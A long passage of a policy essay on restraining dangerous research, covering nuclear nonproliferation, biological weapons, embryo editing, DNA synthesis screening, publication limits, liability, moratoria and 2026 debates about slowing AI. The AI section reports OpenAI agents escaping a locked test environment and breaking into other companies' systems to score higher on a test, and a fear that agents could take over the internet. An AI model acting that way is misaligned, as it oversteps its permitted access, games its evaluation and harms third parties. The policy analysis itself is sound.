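The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if no official had classified it. The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs by the end of 1952.

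The design of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret for longer. Only a few governments knew it until the late 1970s, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. The staff believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. The governments that knew the secret had all chosen to keep it, so this is another example of the unilateralist's curse. But building a hydrogen bomb takes more than the design. It also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much easier to control than ideas.

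### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different approach. Other countries were going to learn nuclear science anyway, so the United States would share civilian technology with those that promised to use it peacefully and, in time, accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The United States and other suppliers helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors.

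India's case showed the weakness of relying on promises. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and in May 1974 exploded a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful test. Supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports.

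Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear programmes generally lead to weapons. In a 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that a power programme provides useful skills but also makes a weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

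Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge, including those for research reactors, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. Some research reactors, including one in India, are better suited to making plutonium for weapons than ordinary power reactors are. Countries that already want a bomb may also be more eager for foreign help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. The two studies give a good reason to supervise nuclear assistance closely, but only a weak reason to oppose nuclear power in general.

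### Inspection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection a general obligation. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, known as safeguards, but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Safeguards work much like a financial audit:

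1. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where.
2. Inspectors compare the records with their own counts, measurements and samples.
3. Seals and cameras reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The IAEA investigates any discrepancy, paying particular attention to amounts that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

An audit can miss nuclear material that a government never declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting for years. Since 1997 countries have had the option of agreeing to stronger inspections that cover undeclared sites, but they don't have to. They can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb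 in 2006.

Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963, when there were four nuclear-armed states, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As far as is publicly known, North Korea is the only country to have accepted the treaty's ban and later built a bomb.

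The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy's warning may have exaggerated the number of countries that wanted a bomb. American security guarantees reduced the need for one in West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But inspections made promises easier to believe, so a country could hold back without simply trusting its neighbours.

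### The treaty after the 2026 conference

The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. The latest, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticising Iran by name. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

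In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that regional disputes also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and its members still expressed general support for it, but the conference's president called a third failure "disastrous".

The loss of inspections in Iran is a more direct threat. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that by mid-November, inspectors still had no access to the sites damaged in 2025 and could not verify what had happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. They had inspected only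 the Bushehr power plant since the 2025 attacks. Iran says it cannot discuss resuming other inspections while the United States threatens to attack it again. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament are discussing withdrawal from the treaty.

Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the attacks on Iran. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, so governments could see the attacks as a warning against breaking the rules. But a government that fears attack could also decide that it is dangerous to tell inspectors where its facilities are. If many governments decided this, inspections would become much less useful.

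### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for verifying that its members comply. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. Biological facilities would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample can be grown into a new stockpile within days.

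The Soviet Union hid much of its illegal biological weapons programme in Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed much of the wider programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

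The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence for the objection that restraint lets others get ahead. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet Union went on to build a much larger one. But the Soviet Union is not known to have gained any military advantage from its lead. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and American planners had doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in war. The United States therefore gave up little by stopping, and could keep its promise even if others broke theirs. A country without another means of deterrence might have found this much harder.

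### Editing embryos

The norm against using edited human embryos to start a pregnancy began with even fewer formal arrangements to uphold it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that starting such a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries also had laws against it, but many laboratories and fertility clinics had most of the necessary skills.

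In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells. The girls had little to gain, because doctors could already safely keep a father with HIV from infecting his children. The changes also did not match the natural mutation known to protect against the virus.

Several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies, and some had advised against them, but nobody raised the alarm publicly in time. His university dismissed him afterwards, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who had announced similar plans, did not go ahead after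 Russia's health ministry called such work premature.

By the end of 2025, no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. One reason is that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. The norm against creating gene-edited babies could become harder to maintain if editing becomes safer and companies offer to improve healthy embryos. American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

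### What made restraint last

Ord (2022) cautions against using the development of the atomic bomb to predict later events, because things might not happen the same way twice. Still, the same conditions help explain several of these cases.

| Case | Who could go ahead | How visible the work was | What they stood to gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939 | A few laboratories | Hard to see before publication | Credit and funding | One refusal ended the plan |
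| Nuclear weapons | Countries that could obtain special materials | Large plants, often open to inspectors | Security, for threatened countries | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Biological weapons | Many countries | Easy to hide | Little, for countries with nuclear weapons | A huge secret breach |
| Edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Easy to hide until a birth | Fame, but little medical benefit | One known breach |

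Having few suppliers helps because they can agree on conditions and refuse customers who reject them. But small numbers were not enough in 1939, when Joliot's team had a lot to lose by staying silent. The embryo norm has held better even though far more people could break it, mainly because most of them have little reason to. Where countries would gain more by breaking a restraint, visible facilities become more important, since each country needs to know that its rivals are not cheating.

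Shared fear can persuade scientists to hold back despite a strong interest in going ahead. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but now felt that the country was practically at war. But fear of a rival can also push scientists to go ahead. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he worried that Germany was building one, so he told colleagues and helped start Britain's bomb project. Competing AI developers face a similar pressure. Such pressure is also why RAND's researchers advise the United States to work openly with China to prevent mirror bacteria.

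Mirror bacteria meet most of these conditions for now. They do worst on visibility, which will matter more as the work becomes cheaper. Restraint is harder to maintain in research on enhanced viruses, because scientists can build careers on it and disagree about the danger. An American ban will not stop laboratories elsewhere from publishing a dangerous method, but it can reduce the number of places where an accident could happen.

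## Which tools can stop the harm and spare the benefit?

Governments, companies and journals have narrower tools than outright bans. These apply at different stages of a project, from the grant application to the published paper and its consequences.

### Review before funding

Rejecting a dangerous experiment at the proposal stage wastes little, since nobody has bought equipment or learned anything dangerous yet. But reviewers can't examine every proposal closely, so they need a way to pick out the risky ones. They can check whether the experiment uses a pathogen on a list, or ask what the experiment is likely to produce.

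American rules issued in 2012 covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, so most scientists could easily tell that their work was exempt. But the rules missed dangerous work on anything else. Mousepox, the subject of the Australian experiment published in 2001, was not on the list. Under the policy of July 2026, coverage depends instead on the expected outcomes of the research, which the US Government describes as a "risk-based approach". This can cover any pathogen, but it leaves more room for disagreement about which outcomes to expect.

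An outcome rule might also have missed the mousepox experiment, because the researchers were trying to make mice infertile for pest control and did not expect to create a deadlier virus. Review therefore has to continue as results arrive, and the 2026 policy requires scientists to keep reassessing funded work and to halt it if the danger grows. A sensible system would combine a short list, for quick decisions about the worst pathogens, with an outcome rule for alarming experiments on anything else.

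Review takes a lot of staff time, and participants in Gillum and colleagues' 2024 workshop complained that the government was not funding it. They also feared that research would move to places with weaker rules. There is little evidence on how much dangerous work review prevents, since the committee that began work in 2017 saw only a handful of experiments. Review also depends on scientists being candid about their own projects, and Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements.

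### Control of materials and people

The US select agent rules, which Congress strengthened after the anthrax letters of 2001, also restrict access to samples. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. It must keep an inventory and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access.

These rules keep dangerous samples away from outsiders but do less to stop insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a licensing system would probably have approved the attacker. The government now requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents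 to keep assessing their staff after hiring them.

The controls also seem to have made research less efficient. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that research on anthrax or Ebola cost two to five times as much per paper after the stricter laws as before. Some of this increase may have come from the surge in biodefence funding after 2001, because new money takes years to lead to papers.

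### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it from scratch. A customer sends a sequence, the string of letters that spells out a gene, and the company posts the finished DNA. Gene synthesis screening adds two checks:

1. **The sequence.** Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the American rules of 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it examined the order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code.
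2. **The customer.** If the order contains such a sequence, the company checks that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, also asks everyone involved to keep records of where these sequences go.

A rough calculation shows why companies need both checks. Suppose that one order in a million comes from someone planning harm, and that the software flags 99% of those orders and 1% of all others. Out of 100 million orders, it would flag 99 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones. Even correct matches usually come from honest customers, such as vaccine researchers. Someone therefore has to check the buyer, and the resulting delay is the main burden on honest laboratories.

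OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by the White House science office, told agencies to make the scientists they fund buy only from companies that screen. It left companies to vouch for their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main changes:

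- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening software and test it with simulated attacks.
- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.
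- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026) writes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, that the bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a heavy burden on biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy applies only to newly sold synthesizers and that scientists can also alter organisms without ordering DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

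The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organisations that receive federal money. A supplier with no such customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. On 29 January, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would address this, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers.

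Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees rare agreement among the two parties and industry but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In mid-November the Senate bill and a similar one in the House were still pending. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to act.

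The European Union has no common screening rules. Its proposed Biotech Act, published on 16 December 2025, would create them, though *European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) describes the law mainly as a way to make European health biotechnology more competitive. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) argues that differing or missing national rules raise costs, put some companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. An annex lists the technologies and sequences the law would control. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, wants governments to license end users too, as they do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, so it was then still far from becoming law.

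Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, because a person who abandons an order rarely explains why. Tests of the software are more informative. In 2025 researchers reported that AI-designed proteins had exposed weaknesses in screening tools, which developers then partly fixed.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If screening and accuracy were independent, about 72% of suppliers would do both. The others would matter much more if an attacker could identify them, so Monrad and colleagues also want public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are weak. But this secrecy also prevents honest customers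 from putting pressure on weak suppliers to improve by avoiding them. Regulators could apply this pressure instead by giving each supplier its test results privately and suspending those that don't fix the faults.

### Limits on publication

Once a scientist has written a paper, editors can only limit how far the knowledge spreads. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence can be dangerous, but so can a general idea without details. Drawing attention to a fact can also increase the danger, even if the fact is already public.

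In December 2011 the US biosecurity board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to share those details with scientists and health officials who needed them. But the government had no working system for this, and export and freedom of information laws made it hard to create one quickly.

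In March 2012, after reviewing revised versions of the H5N1 papers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and government officials had given the board new information. The board also knew that the only practical alternative to full publication was to withhold the details from almost everyone, including people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

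Redaction would have come late in any case. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, so other virologists already knew that such a virus was possible. Because of the dispute, a much larger audience then learned that the missing details were valuable. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, gives some reason to take this effect seriously. He wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Silence can also attract attention, as it did when Flerov noticed that nuclear papers had stopped appearing.

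Withholding works better when it is narrow and has a clear end. In 2013 researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but held back its genetic sequence because no treatment was known to work. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence became public. Until then, other scientists could not check the work properly, which is the usual drawback of withholding. Researchers who withhold results also lose credit if a rival publishes first.

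Scientists and funders can reduce these problems by agreeing on a plan before the experiment begins. The US Government lists advance notice to journals among the safeguards a risky project may need, and suggests that editors consider reviewing such papers more strictly.

### Tiered access to data and software

Tiered access could provide the system that officials lacked in 2012. Anyone can read the general findings, but only approved people can see the sensitive parts. NIH already uses tiered access to protect the privacy of people who donate genetic data. Researchers can browse summaries freely, but to see individual records they must state their purpose and have their institution's support.

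The researchers who tested screening tools against AI-designed proteins took a similar approach, giving their most sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a Geneva biosecurity nonprofit that checks who is asking for access and why. This lets scientists with a good reason examine the work without making it public. It is too early to know whether the checks are reliable or how long honest applicants have to wait. Scientists at small or little-known institutions may find it especially hard to prove they are legitimate.

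Biological design software, such as AI models that propose new proteins, needs a different kind of control because users can do more with it than read it. A developer that runs the software on its own computers can check users, record what they do and withdraw access, but it loses these powers if it lets people download the software. Some developers therefore leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes released in 2025, exclude viruses that infect animals and plants. This also makes the model less useful for research on those viruses, and people who download the model can retrain it on virus data that remain public.

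Controls on software are weak without controls on the most sensitive data, and neither helps against an attacker who doesn't need AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of prevention. The case for restricting data is strongest for new results that few people have, because nobody can withdraw the large collections of pathogen genomes that are already public.

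### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes the people who run a risk pay for the harm, whether or not a regulator foresaw it. Compulsory insurance can cover some of the damage that a laboratory or company could not pay for itself, and the United States has used it for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would not cover the largest possible accident, and companies did not want to build reactors without protection. The Act now divides the cost of an accident at a large reactor as follows:

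1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. All the operators in the country share the next part, at up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. The operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

Sharing the second part gives each company a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident, so the system can handle a moderate accident. It has never faced a disaster, and Fukushima cost roughly ten times as much as the whole American fund.

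In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed that laboratories doing dangerous gain-of-function research should have to pay for the risk, for example by buying insurance. Funders would then see the price of that risk when comparing the research with safer experiments. If each expected death counts as $10 million, a laboratory would pay $20 billion a year under Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 2,000 deaths a year, but $400,000 under Fouchier's estimate of 0.04. Insurers would have a financial reason to find out which estimate was closer to the truth, and could charge laboratories less for taking better precautions.

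A cap on liability would remove most of this benefit. If a laboratory has a 0.01% yearly chance of starting a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But if its liability is capped at $16 billion, the expected claims are only $1.6 million a year. A government could charge the laboratory for the remaining risk, but it would have to estimate that risk itself, which would reopen the dispute that insurance was supposed to settle.

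Victims would also have to show where the virus came from, and the unresolved origin of COVID-19 suggests how hard that could be. Misuse cases would be harder still, because a court would have to decide whether the scientists who published a method should pay for what a terrorist did with it. Liability is therefore most useful for accidents that investigators can trace and that leave the courts able to function.

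### Ending a moratorium

A moratorium can interrupt a project at any stage, and how much benefit is lost depends heavily on how the moratorium ends. The simplest way is to set an end date, which forces people to reconsider the halt but may arrive before anyone has learned enough. In 2012, for example, influenza researchers began a pause that was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

A halt can also be set to end when someone completes a task. The 1974 pause worked well partly because the scientists who wanted to resume their experiments could complete the task themselves, by meeting to agree on precautions. By contrast, the American virologists whose projects are on hold cannot write the guidance or set up the review body they are waiting for.

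A pause may become something close to a ban if only others can meet the condition for ending it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Almost fifty years later, the federal government still had not approved one.

A moratorium can also last until the evidence meets some standard. This suits mirror bacteria, since a fixed date would end the protection even if the danger remained. But a vague standard lets the moratorium's supporters demand ever more evidence and its opponents claim too early that it has been met. The 2024 proposal would be stronger if its supporters named the experiments that could change their minds.

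In 2019 Eric Lander, Paul Berg and 16 other scientists and ethicists combined these approaches in a proposal on edited human embryos. They suggested that for a fixed period, perhaps five years, countries forbid any attempt to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, judged the use justified and found broad support among its own people. These conditions are demanding, but a government that wants to proceed can meet them by its own efforts.

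Whoever imposes a moratorium should also state who will gather the missing evidence, who will pay for it, and what will happen by default if the evidence is still unclear on the agreed date. The halt should continue if the worst outcome would be global and irreversible, but if it is a local accident, the halt should lapse unless someone makes a new case for it.

Most of the tools work only against a danger that someone has already described, but liability and moratoria can also deal with surprises.

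| Tool | Stage | How narrowly it aims | Does someone need to know the harm in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding review by list | Before the work starts | Narrowly, at named pathogens | Yes, to write the list |
| Funding review by outcome | Before the work starts, then as results arrive | Fairly narrowly, if reviewers agree on what to expect | Partly: reviewers must be able to predict the kind of harm |
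| Control of materials and people | When a laboratory obtains or handles a sample | Narrowly, at listed agents and the people who use them | Yes |
| Gene synthesis screening | When a laboratory orders or makes DNA | Narrowly, although many honest orders need a second look | Yes, for the sequence check; less so for the customer check |
| Limits on publication | After the result, before it spreads | Narrowly if editors remove one detail, broadly if they withhold a paper | Yes |
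| Tiered access | When others ask for data or software | Narrowly, at sensitive material and unapproved users | Yes, to decide what is sensitive |
| Liability and insurance | Payment after harm, with an incentive beforehand | Broadly, at any harm that a court can trace | No, though insurers need some estimate to set a price |
| Moratorium | Any stage | Broadly, at a whole line of work | No, but there must be a credible reason to fear it |

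## Should AI be slowed before its harms are shown?

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards than it had used before, without knowing whether the model needed them. It feared the model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The company's rules require the stricter safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, or when nobody has yet shown that it falls well short of that level. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had established that its previous model did not need these safeguards but could not yet do so for Opus 4.

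The safeguards were narrow. Software screens users' questions and the model's answers for extended help with such weapons, but does not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without screening. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. If the weights were a one-terabyte file and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give staff time to notice.

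This precaution has fairly small drawbacks. Screening takes some extra computing power and occasionally blocks a legitimate question, but Anthropic can drop it if tests show that the model is safe without it. It also passes Steel's test, since screening could hardly cause a catastrophe. Its weakness is that the company wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next, stricter level of safeguards by the time it reached this one, and had not publicly done so when Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. The American policy on high-risk research does not provide an outside check, because it exempts most purely computational work.

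### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the screening software switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The models included Opus 4, so the study was close to a direct test of whether beginners could have misused that model.

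Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help.

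The result is some evidence that the safeguards on Opus 4 were unnecessary, at least against beginners. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In their pooled estimate, AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

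The trial reveals even less about later models. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which newer, specialised systems do less often. A trained biologist would also be better than a beginner at spotting bad advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The recombinant DNA tests of the 1970s stayed useful because the laboratory bacterium did not change, whereas companies had already replaced the models in this trial by the time it appeared in February 2026.

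### Pacing the frontier

Screening one kind of answer has few drawbacks, but slowing the whole field could delay medical treatments and much else. The argument over a slowdown became urgent after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to get a higher score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

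A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The request is modest, since the tools would give governments the option to slow AI down without committing them to do so.

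Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. The July incident is good evidence that agents can attack targets nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence about how much damage stronger agents would do.

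In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the most advanced models. It would require:

- risk assessments by the companies, and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to develop its successors;
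- government power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. But in June his company had asked for a global agreement to pause or at least slow development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

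### How much time would this buy?

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). It will also try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

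Forecasters quickly estimated the effects of slowing AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its similar results are not independent confirmation.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
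|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

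The six-week delay gains so little time because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims could be true, because a company can lose sales by releasing an AI model late even if its research hardly slows. The delay could also be worthwhile if it improves security, regardless of how much time it gains.

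The waiting period would slow AI less than Amodei suggests when he compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even their figure of 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. He assumes that the danger is close, which is what the two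 sides disagree about.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). That is a real risk. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

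The charge of self-protection fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period for the most capable models would mainly restrain the leading companies and help their competitors catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) sensibly supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

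According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. Liability alone would give too little protection against an AI-assisted pandemic, for the same reasons it would against a laboratory leak. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restriction. They expect AI to change society over decades, because companies and public services adopt new technology slowly, however quickly it improves. That would leave time to notice most harms and respond. They also argue that limiting powerful models to a few organizations would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and that any leak could defeat the policy.

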